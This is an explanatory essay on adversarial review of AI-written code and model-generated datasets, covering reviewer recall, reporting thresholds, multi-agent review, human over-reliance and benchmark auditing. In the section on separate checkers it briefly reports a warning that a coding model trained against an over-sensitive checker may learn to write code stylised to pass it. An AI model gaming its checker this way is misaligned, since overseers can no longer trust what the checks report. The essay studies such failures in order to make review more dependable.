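Giving a reviewing agent access to the repository doesn't guarantee that it will understand the code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half surfaced later. The agents could explore the repository, but nobody told them there was a bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. On another 800 tasks from two very large private repositories, performance dropped by as much as 25.5%.

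The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do. Similarly, a comment such as "refunds above $500 need approval" could lead a reviewer to miss that the code sets the limit at 5,000. The prompt could tell the reviewer to treat the author's description as a claim to check.

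Reviewers sometimes need knowledge that isn't in the code. OpenAI lets teams supply it as review rules in a file called AGENTS.md (Srikanth, 2026, *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*). One rule protects the name of an internal message because another service listens for that name, even though renaming it looks like harmless tidying. On test changes that broke such rules, reviewers with the rules made 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% without them.

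These rules are directed questions that a team writes down once, so the comparison, like KatanaLarp's experiment, measures how much it helps to tell the reviewer what matters. Srikanth also found that broad rules create noise, and advises keeping each rule narrow, stating what a safe change would look like, and testing the rule on a change that breaks it, a safe one and an unrelated one. The shop could write, "An order gets at most one refund, even if two servers receive the request at the same moment."

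### Running the code

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents that could run code spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running anything. Claude Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often, which helped it find a few bugs that the others missed. For one of these bugs, it installed the development tools and built a small program to prove that a file was missing from the finished software.

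OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, gives this job to a separate agent. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith explain that one agent reads the change while another uses the software. The second agent starts the server, sends requests as a user would, and posts its commands and their output. If several approaches fail, it reports what it couldn't verify. The second agent adds a generation pass to the review. On the refund endpoint, it could request $600 without approval and show that the money went out, but it would probably still miss the double payment.

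### Specialists and a coordinator

Cloudflare divides each review among up to seven agents, which cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the upkeep of AGENTS.md. Each agent labels its findings as critical, warning or suggestion. A coordinator running on a stronger model then merges duplicates, drops speculative findings and nitpicks, and checks uncertain findings against the source code. A critical finding blocks the change, but a single warning doesn't.

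The prompts also list what not to report. The security agent, for example, has to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and problems in code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts, but the exclusions could also suppress real defects. An agent that doesn't know how many servers the shop runs might well dismiss the double payment as a theoretical risk.

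In the first 30 days measured, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 changes, some of them several times, and produced about 1.2 findings per review. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. Engineers can force an approval by writing "break glass", and did so on 0.6% of changes. That low rate shows that the reviewer rarely obstructed engineers, but a reviewer that leans towards approval would rarely do so anyway. Cloudflare gives no figures for false alarms or misses. It also says the security agent had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but by its own counts the share for code quality was 8.6%.

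The number of agents depends mostly on the size of the change. A change of ten lines or fewer gets one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, unless it touches many files or its location suggests it affects security. The refund endpoint, at eight lines, is under that limit. Yang and colleagues found that agents did worse on larger and more mixed changes, so size does predict how hard a bug is to find. But it is a poor guide to how much damage a bug can do. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change that looked routine and would have broken a live service's login checks.

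Cloudflare hasn't published a comparison between its team of agents and a single agent. Yang and colleagues tested several teams built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which on average found 2.8 percentage points more of the known bugs than a single agent, at 3.7 times the cost. Asking one agent for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity, added 5.3 points at about the same cost. The team most like Cloudflare's, in which a coordinator sends out agents to explore different directions, found 6 points more of the bugs that people had missed but about 4 points less of the bugs that people had caught.

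These results favour a better prompt over more agents, although the comprehensive prompt barely helped Claude Opus 5, which already reported about six findings per change. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 4.6 findings per change instead of 3.1. The study measured only recall, so some of the extra findings may be false alarms.

### When a finding is worth reporting

OpenAI's reviewer should report a finding only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let P be the probability that the finding is right, S the saving if it is, V the cost of verifying it, and F the further cost of a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues give the value of a finding as

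P × S − V − (1 − P) × F.

This is positive when

P > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose verification takes a programmer 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If a defect would take up 120 minutes later, the reviewer should report it when P, the probability that it is real, is above 30/140, or 21%. If it would take up only 15 minutes, P has to be above 30/35, or 86%. A defect that would take up less than 10 minutes, as most spelling and style problems would, is never worth reporting, even when the reviewer is certain, because checking the report takes longer.

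The time needed to verify a finding makes a large difference:

| Time to verify | Defect worth 120 minutes | Defect worth 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, with a test that shows the fault | 16% | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 21% | 86% |
| 60 minutes | 57% | Never |

Checking a single review comment can take an hour. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described spending that long on a comment that looked wrong but turned out to be right. Evidence makes comments quicker to check, so a reviewer that has to attach a failing test, or at least cite the code and the requirement it breaks, can report more of its suspicions.

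The formula relies on the reviewer to estimate P, so if a model is confident about faults it has invented, they will pass any threshold. A team can correct for this by recording how often each kind of finding turns out to be right. The formula also treats every finding separately, although repeated false alarms can lead developers to stop reading the findings and miss the real ones. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer recalled an early review bot so noisy that people were going to ignore it.

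### CriticGPT and its adjustable threshold

In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. To train it, the company paid people to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Each person then ranked several critiques of the code they had altered, which was easier than judging critiques of unfamiliar code because they knew what the critic should find. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward for the critic.

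When CriticGPT reviewed a program, a search procedure generated 28 samples and chose the critique with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised.

Raising λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could therefore adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required repeating the whole training process at each one.

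People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and flagged fewer invented ones. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that they sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about a problem that didn't exist. CriticGPT also worked only on short pieces of code, with no access to a repository, which is one reason OpenAI considered it unsuitable for everyday code review.

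### One checker for training and another for programmers

OpenAI now uses different checkers for training its coding models and for helping programmers. In training, a checker scores the code that a model writes, and if it misses a bug, the model can learn to repeat it. A false alarm doesn't waste a programmer's time. In the formula, V and F are close to zero, so the threshold is too, and it makes sense for the checker to be over-sensitive. The training checker may also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended.

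False alarms in training can still do harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code to get past an over-sensitive checker. They conclude that a single checker for both jobs could fail at both. Cloudflare similarly distinguishes its code reviewer, which reports little, from its vulnerability scanner, which deliberately over-reports.

### What authors do with the comments

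The deployed Codex reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer may be less accurate on model-written code, but people may also care less about details in code they didn't write, or give Codex different kinds of work.

A changed line is only a rough sign that a comment was right. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the defect. It reports that 73.8% of comments were resolved at the manufacturer Beko, which looks much better than OpenAI's figures but may measure something else. The same caution applies to Anthropic's reviewer, which raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked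 fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but they may not have marked every false alarm they ignored. Its average review costs $15 to $25, more than ten times as much as Cloudflare's.

OpenAI separately tested how much computing the reviewer needs, using bugs that people had already confirmed. Even on a small computing budget, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people, so a team cutting its review spending should probably not start with AI-written code. The confirmed bugs came from an earlier review model's comments, so the test excludes bugs that such models never find.

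### When the review stops

A team can repeat a review on the same code or on a corrected version, and the case for the second is much stronger.

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested repeated reviews of unchanged work on the same 30 artifacts, each with five planted errors. After a first review, the reviewer asked questions, received answers from a separate session, and reviewed the artifact again. The average number of errors found rose from 2.6 to 3.0, while false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5. A second review by a fresh session, with no information from the first, found 3.1 errors and raised 9.7 false alarms.

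Song's conclusion that one round is best is too strong. In the precision figures, repeated descriptions of a real error count as wrong findings. If we merge the duplicates, precision still falls after the question-and-answer round, but from 34% to 26% instead of from 30% to 20%. About one in ten of the extra round's new findings was real. If verifying each finding takes 10 minutes and each false alarm takes another 20, the extra round is worthwhile if an average error would waste more than 280 minutes. Errors in payment code may well meet that condition, but errors in a slide presentation rarely will.

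Each fix adds code that nobody has reviewed. Cloudflare's system reviews a change 2.7 times on average, mostly because engineers keep pushing fixes. On each re-review, it receives its earlier findings, drops the fixed ones, repeats the others, and normally accepts a developer's "won't fix". This keeps the discussion from starting over, but it also lets a developer dismiss a real defect.

Qiu and Gill run the tests before accepting code, even when their reviewer and critic both approve it at once. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an audit of a system's prompts that stopped after its first clean pass, in round nine. The paper recommends two clean passes in a row, because the same model can give different results on the same material. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a defect, one pass has a 40% chance of missing it, and two independent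 passes have a 16% chance of both missing it. If the chance of noticing it is only 4%, as it was when Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed KatanaLarp's retry wrapper without a directed question, two passes both miss the defect 92% of the time. Repeating a review helps when the reviewer missed the defect by chance, but does very little when the reviewer isn't considering the right condition.

A loop that waits for a clean pass may also never end if the reviewer always finds something to report. A cap on the number of rounds prevents this, but *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) objects that a cap doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. It proposes stopping when the output is no longer changing or improving. For code, it is more useful to stop when the required tests pass, every directed question has an answer, and no finding above the reporting threshold remains open.

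### What is left to people

Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. They estimate that the two together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the open-source tasks. The study was designed so that people had caught half the bugs before merging, and Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points.

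That sum assumes that people would still catch everything they caught without the agent. If they stopped looking whenever the agent approved a change, detection would fall to the agent's own 71.9%. OpenAI considers this a serious risk, and Trębacz reported that people were already becoming reliant on the reviewer. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 46% of developers worried that over-reliance would lead to shallower reviews. Developers offered useful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review but not for this one.

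Scrutiny of AI-written code seems to be declining. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests by AI agents in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality.

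*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes. Because both rates fell, something besides trust in AI-written code must be involved, perhaps the volume of work.

Some companies reserve human attention for risky changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. Most AI-written changes must pass fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of an incident, and an AI reviewer that classifies every part of the change as safe. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later reversed its changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and incidents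 were one fiftieth as common.

RADAR selects the safest changes, so they would have caused fewer incidents no matter who reviewed them. The figures do suggest that the selection works. The refund endpoint would probably not qualify, because RADAR excludes code subject to US financial-reporting controls and leaves business-logic changes that need human judgment to a person.

### A review plan for the refund endpoint

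The shop can combine these methods as follows. No experiment has tested this exact sequence, and the order is partly a matter of judgment.

1. **Write the rules.** A person who knows the business lists what must be true: refunds above $500 need approval, every refund appears in the ledger, and an order gets at most one refund even if two servers receive the request together. The third rule isn't in the specification, so the model can't be relied on to supply it.
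2. **Set the level of review by the possible damage.** The endpoint sends money, so it gets a full review despite having only eight lines.
3. **Run the generation pass.** A session that hasn't seen the code writes tests from the rules. They include refunds of $500 and $501, a count of ledger entries, and two requests forced to overlap. Each of the three defects should make a test fail.
4. **Correct the code and run the adversarial pass.** A strong model in a fresh session gets the rules, the repository and permission to run code. The prompt tells it to treat comments and descriptions as unproven, and asks directed questions about the corrected code, such as what happens if the money goes out but the new ledger entry fails. It may report that it found nothing.
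5. **Demand evidence and try to refute each finding.** The reviewer names the situation that causes the fault and the rule it breaks, and attaches a test if possible. Another agent then looks for code that contradicts the finding. The complaint about refunds larger than the purchase price should end here. For a missing feature, the reviewer can cite the rule and list the places it searched.
6. **Apply the reporting threshold.** A possible double payment deserves a report even at fairly low odds. An awkward variable name doesn't.
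7. **Review each correction, then stop.** The review ends when the tests pass on the final version, the directed questions have answers and no reportable finding is open. After two or three rounds without agreement, a person decides.
8. **Have a person approve the release.** That person reads the rules and the tests before seeing the AI's verdict, and checks whether they describe what the shop wants. This order might reduce the temptation to trust a clean review.

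The shop should also save the original endpoint so it can test the reviewer later. OpenAI describes how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested Codex by reconstructing pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and running the reviewer on each. Whenever the shop changes the model or the prompt, it can run the reviewer on the faulty endpoint and on the corrected version. A good reviewer will find the three defects in the first and report none in the second.

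## How is adversarial review of AI-generated datasets set up before use?

A dataset needs a check of its individual items and a check of the set as a whole. To check the items, a checker compares each question with its answer and grading rule. To check the set, someone lists what it should contain and counts what is there. In two cases where developers measured the result, checking cut the share of wrong model-written items, from 9.5% to about 2% in one and from 22% to about 1% in the other. Deleting every flagged item also removes sound ones, probably including many of the hardest.

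Suppose the shop wants to test a customer-service chatbot. It asks a model to write 10,000 questions about refunds, each with a reference answer and a rule for grading the chatbot's reply. Each item is much simpler than the refund endpoint, but nobody has time to read all 10,000 carefully, and the items usually can't be checked by running them. A faulty program eventually pays someone the wrong amount, but a wrong reference answer only makes a good chatbot score badly, and the shop may blame the chatbot. The set can also be a poor test even if every item is correct.

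### Faulty items and faulty sets

| Level | Fault | Example in the refund questions |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Wrong answer | The answer says that a refund of exactly $500 needs approval |
| Item | Ambiguous question | "Does a large refund need approval?" |
| Item | Missing information | The question asks whether a customer can get a refund but not whether the order has already had one |
| Item | Broken grader | The grader accepts only "yes" and rejects "Yes, once a manager approves it" |
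| Set | Duplicates | 400 questions differ only in the customer's name |
| Set | Missing kinds of case | No question is about a customer who clicks twice |
| Set | Skewed difficulty | Nearly every amount is far below $500 |

A reviewer who attacks the items one by one can find the first four faults but not the last three. Each of the 400 near-identical questions is good on its own, and the missing case isn't in any item. Prompting the reviewer to be more hostile wouldn't help, because it would still be looking at one item at a time.

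Duplicates are the easiest dataset-level fault to find, since a program can compare the items. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) used simple text matching on a Korean exam benchmark and found 5.36% duplication within the test set and a 5.46% overlap with the training set. Duplicates can also span datasets. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes datasets that appear separate but are new annotations of the same text. It also describes collections that cover a type of harm overall but not in every language.

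Some wrong answers are also easier to see when many items are viewed together. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a language model drafted records about datasets from research papers, and the researchers had to correct 31 of the 68. A further check found 19 errors, all in the field for whether people or AI had produced the data, where the software had entered "mixed" by default. A single "mixed" entry looks plausible, but a long column of them would make most readers suspicious.

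### Listing what the set should cover

To find missing kinds of case, the checker needs to generate a list of possible cases before looking at the items. For the refund questions, the list might combine three refund sizes (below, at and above $500), two approval states and two order states (paid or already refunded), giving twelve combinations. The checker then sorts the 10,000 questions into these groups and looks for any that are empty or nearly empty.

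Yu and Luo (2026), in *CaDO*, tested how much such gaps matter by deliberately damaging three datasets of questions about cause and effect, so they knew where every fault was. They made 30% of the items wrong, removed most of the questions of certain types, skewed the answers towards "yes" or "no", and added a meaningless sentence that appeared mostly with "yes" answers. A model trained on such data can learn to answer "yes" when it sees that sentence, without reasoning.

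In one of the datasets, Yu and Luo had removed 85% of the questions of three types. A small model trained on the damaged set answered 29.3% of the questions of one of these types correctly. Cleaning the set raised this to 53.5%, and also adding questions to fill the gaps raised it to 91.8%, close to the 97.0% from undamaged data. For the other two types, the added questions changed accuracy by less than three points, perhaps because the model could learn those skills from related questions.

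The researchers gave their system the right proportions of question types, but most teams have to work these out, and models aren't reliable at this. *TaxoBench* (2026) analyzed 1,000 model-made classifications of research topics and found that 77.5% were missing core branches. Someone who knows the shop's business should extend the model's list, and the shop could also check it against real customer messages.

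Questions written to fill a gap also need checking. Yu and Luo's system works out the answer first and then has models write the story. Another model translates the finished text into a calculation, and the system keeps the question only if the calculation gives the same answer.

### BenchGuard

Recent auditing systems check the items themselves by looking for contradictions between the parts of a task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a system for auditing benchmarks in which an agent has to write and run code. The auditing model receives the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the computing environment. It works out what the task requires, then checks each part against the others. The prompt lists 14 types of fault: three in the reference solution, five in the grading, three in the instruction and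 three in the environment.

The faults can be very simple mismatches between parts that each look fine alone. One instruction in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, named one input file while the reference solution read another. Another instruction called for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grading script searched for a drug's ordinary name.

BenchGuard's prompt is openly adversarial, since it tells the model that its job is to find bugs in the benchmark. But it also requires the model to merge findings that a single fix would resolve, label a concern as a warning if it can't show harm to the scoring, and drop anything it considers less than 30% likely to be real.

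BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed, although annotators and nine subject experts had already reviewed it. Because BenchGuard found these faults itself, they can't show how many it misses. BixBench, a set of biology tasks, is a better test because experts working independently had revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 separate issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of these issues exactly, and five models together identified 20. Three or more models agreed on only 11, so a majority vote would have discarded nearly half of the 20.

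Keeping every model's findings means someone has to sort out the ones that aren't worth acting on. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, of which 111 at least partly matched an expert's correction. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 and considered 24 of them, spread across five tasks, strong signs of a real inconsistency. In one task, the reference program silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models had flagged this, but the experts had not. On a generous count, about 35% of the findings were worth acting on. Most of the rest were quick to dismiss because each cited its evidence, and sorting them took less than an hour. The audit cost $14.38.

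### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to open a task's files and look for problems with the instruction, environment or evaluation. In static mode, the agent sees only the task and its grading materials. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents attempting the task.

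The auditor imagines giving the instruction to five competent developers who can't see the tests. If most would write something that the tests reject, the task has a fault. Difficulty alone doesn't count as a fault, and the auditor is allowed to report none. This approach is closer to neutral review than BenchGuard's prompt.

In static mode, the system flagged major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers that a program can compare, and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where grading is more complicated. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings and judged 73% correct, or 91% including partial matches. These findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, so precision may differ on the others.

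Wang and colleagues estimated recall using Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Its maintainers had independently proposed repairs for 21 issues, and the audit in trajectory mode had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. An audit costs about 60 cents per task on average.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing any group of tasks that models tend to fail will raise scores, whether or not the tasks are faulty, so these gains don't measure how much the benchmarks had underrated the models. In trajectory mode, the auditor can also see which attempts failed, which could lead it to flag those tasks. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the auditor also flagged tasks that agents had passed, so it wasn't just flagging failures, though it could still lean towards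 difficult tasks.

Scores also depend on which flawed tasks the researchers remove. Among the 15 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, scores rose by 11 to 13 points when the researchers removed tasks with major or minor issues, but by only 4 to 5 points when they removed only those with major issues. Under the audit's definition, a competent developer can work around a minor issue.

Repairing faulty tasks better shows how the faults affected scores. After BenchGuard's audit, the ScienceAgentBench team repaired its benchmark and reported new scores, which ranged from 1.9 points lower to 2.0 points higher than before. Some faults had caused correct answers to be rejected, and others had let wrong answers pass.

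### From human-written to model-written sets

People wrote and reviewed both benchmarks in BenchGuard's main tests. Wang and colleagues also describe their tasks mainly as the work of human experts, and they give no separate rate for model-written ones. The 25.7% therefore doesn't predict how many of the shop's 10,000 questions are faulty.

The method should carry over to AI-generated datasets better than the numbers. If an instruction names one file and the solution reads another, an auditor can see the contradiction whether a person or a model wrote them. Tu and colleagues suggest that human experts leave gaps because they know how they solved the task and forget to mention their choices. A model that writes the solution and the instruction together could easily do the same.

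As with code and its tests, the method is weaker against mistakes that the writer and the auditor share. An auditor that is allowed to edit the dataset can also add mistakes of its own. In Yu and Luo's experiment, a judge running on GPT-6.1 Sol could correct the items in one damaged dataset, and it changed 77 correct answers to wrong ones. It had answered all 77 of those questions wrong itself.

Their own system made only 6 such mistakes on the same dataset. A model translated each question into a formal query without seeing the recorded answer, and a program then calculated the result. The system repaired 508 faulty items, fewer than the judge's 714, because it made no change when the translation was uncertain. Calculation also helped *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) check formal translations of mathematical statements. Numerical tests flagged 41 statements that one dataset labeled correct. All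 41 had real defects, and a language model's check of the meaning had missed many of these defects.

The shop can check part of its set by calculation. Whether a refund needs approval depends on the amount and a fixed limit, so a few lines of code can recompute thousands of answers, as long as the limit in the code is right.

### Deliberately wrong programs

A grader that passes wrong work is harder to notice than one that rejects good work, since few people complain about an undeserved pass. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this weakness with programs written to be wrong.

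Verina is a benchmark in which models write programs and formal specifications. A good specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones, so the benchmark tests each specification on examples of both. The original version had about 13 wrong outputs per task, but invented wrong outputs are often so far off that even a carelessly written specification rejects them.

Take a program that sorts a list of numbers. A model might specify that the output must be in ascending order and as long as the input. That sounds reasonable, but a program that returns nothing but zeros would satisfy it. VeriScale finds cases like this as follows:

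1. Several models write specifications for the task.
2. A more capable model studies each specification and writes a wrong program that the specification will accept.
3. The system runs this program on valid inputs and keeps each output that differs from the reference solution's but still satisfies the specification.
4. These outputs become new tests, which later specifications have to reject.

The wrong programs also help in choosing inputs. For example, the list 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 is worth keeping because six of seven wrong sorting programs fail on it. The seventh reverses the list, which happens to give the right answer here.

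The number of wrong outputs per task rose from about 13 to 1,114, for $58.89 in model fees. GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.8% to 44.4%, and its score for writing programs fell from 96.8% to 86.2%. A reduced version with about a sixth of the tests gave similar scores.

This depends on having a correct reference program. The rule for keeping outputs also works only if each input has one right answer. If a task allows several, a correct output can differ from the reference, and the new test would then penalise a good specification.

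The shop can do something similar without formal specifications. It can ask a model for wrong replies that are likely to pass the grader, and see which ones do. One such reply might answer "yes" and then describe the wrong procedure. VeriScale combines the two ways of checking, because an attack on the specification produces the new tests.

### What happens when every flagged item goes

Suppose 5% of the shop's 10,000 questions are faulty, and a checker has 80% recall and flags 10% of the sound questions by mistake.

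| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Left after deleting them | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

Deleting all 1,350 flagged questions reduces the share of faulty ones from 5% to 1.2%, but 70% of the deleted questions are sound. Lowering the decision threshold would delete more sound questions.

Losing 950 sound questions matters little unless the checker removes some kinds of question more often than others. Suppose 1,900 of the sound questions are hard, and the checker wrongly flags 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Then 570 of the 950 false alarms are hard questions, and removing all 950 lowers the share of hard questions among the sound ones from 20% to about 16%. The chatbot will score better on the cleaned set without having improved.

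*Variation in Verification* (2025) gives good reason to expect such a pattern. In its experiments, models rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, while their ability to recognise wrong answers didn't change consistently. On the harder problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution.

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) examined how the strictness of testing affects training data. Models wrote programming problems, solutions and tests, and the researchers kept only the solutions that passed. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one improved the model trained on the data by 3 points. When three or four were required, performance declined again and the share of hard problems in the data shrank. In a separate comparison, with relaxed tests for both groups, models trained on a harder mix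 of problems scored 6 points higher on average than models trained on an easier mix.

The loss is sometimes narrower. *InfoSynth* (2026) found no strong bias in the topics that survived its filter, although the filter removed problems that needed exact calculation because models couldn't write correct tests for them.

Some filters remove hard problems on purpose. *Magistral* (2025) describes dropping mathematics training problems that the model couldn't solve in 16 attempts, as well as those where most attempts agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference. This is a sensible way to find wrong reference answers in a large, noisy collection, and a model may learn little from problems it never solves. In an evaluation set, the same filter would remove correct questions that the model consistently gets wrong, which are the ones the shop most needs.

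The alternative is to have people review the questions the checker flags. At two minutes each, the 1,350 flagged questions would take 45 hours. If the reviewers repair the 400 faulty ones and keep the rest, the shop still has all 10,000 questions, and 1% of them are faulty. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) shows why this can be worth the time. People reviewed the translated test items that an automated judge still rejected after attempts to correct them, and only 54.8% needed changes.

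### Error rates before and after review

In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers used much the same procedure on a model-written dataset. Each of its 12,726 items has a product description and a claim about the product, such as that its color is silver. A label records whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. Seven models, each with three prompts, served as 21 judges that labeled every item themselves, and the researchers compared the majority's label with the original. This is a generation pass, because none of the judges had to look for errors.

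The majority disagreed with the original label on 1,416 items. Experts examined all of these and found that 946 of the original labels were wrong. They also checked 400 items on which the majority had agreed with the label, and overturned 12. From this, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that the labels were 90.5% accurate before the review and 97.9% accurate after it.

These figures imply that the judges caught about 78% of the wrong labels and falsely flagged about 4% of the right ones. They had about the same recall as the shop's imaginary checker and raised fewer false alarms. The paper also reports that the judges had 98% precision at detecting bad labels, which is hard to reconcile with 946 out of 1,416. The judges cost $290.50, not counting the experts' time. The 21 judges tended to make the same mistakes, so the researchers estimate that their votes were worth about 2.6 independent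 ones.

*VisionFoundry* (2026) reports a larger improvement on a much smaller sample. It generated images with questions and answers, and used a model to filter them. People then checked 140 items and found 31 wrong. The filter had rejected 30 of those and 10 correct ones, leaving 1 wrong item among 100. With so few items, the true error rate after filtering could easily be several percent.

An audit of 150 programming tasks for *X-Coder* (2026) found wrong reference solutions in 12.7% of the tasks and wrong test results in the same share. Of the wrong test results, 94% occurred because tasks without a stated input and output format got tests with empty answers. A simple rule can remove these faults, so it makes sense to look for patterns in the first few dozen faults before reviewing every item. The developers added such a rule, but the audit doesn't include an error rate for the final dataset.

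*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used a model judge to filter 4,413 generated examples of agents at work, and the judge discarded 1,542 of them. The researchers tested the judge by comparing it with another model on 100 examples, and the two agreed on 91%. This agreement shows that the choice of judge made little difference, but it doesn't show that either model was right, so the error rate is unknown both before and after filtering.

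### Inspecting a random sample

After the repairs, the shop can estimate how many faulty questions remain by having people inspect a random sample. If a share p of the questions is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains no faulty question is about

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 300 random questions contain no faults, the shop can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n, so 100 clean questions give a limit of 3%. After the shop deleted everything flagged, 1.2% of the remaining questions were faulty, so a random sample of 300 from that set would have only a 3% chance of being clean.

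The sample has to come from the whole set, including the questions that the checker passed. The inspectors also have to miss nothing. If they notice only half of the faults, a clean sample of 300 gives a limit of 2%, and if they notice a third, as the better doctors' results with AI-drafted messages might suggest, the limit is 3%. The shop can measure this by planting some known faults in the sample. (With two inspectors it could also try capture-recapture, which tends to underestimate what is left.)

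Reviewers can disagree a lot about what counts as a fault. In *Dual Optimal* (2026), a model judge and a graduate student separately audited generated examples that had already passed a filter. The judge flagged 5.6% of the scenarios as unrealistic, and the student flagged 2.4%. The paper concludes that the judge was too sensitive because it reported more faults on every criterion. But the student may have missed some faults, and only a third opinion on the disputed examples could settle which reviewer was right.

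A clean sample can also miss faults concentrated in one group of questions. If only 20 of the 300 are about refunds above $500 and none of them has a fault, the fault rate in that group could still be as high as about 14%. The shop can use the list it made to check coverage to pick more questions from the groups that matter most. Sampling won't reveal a kind of case that is missing from both the questions and the list.
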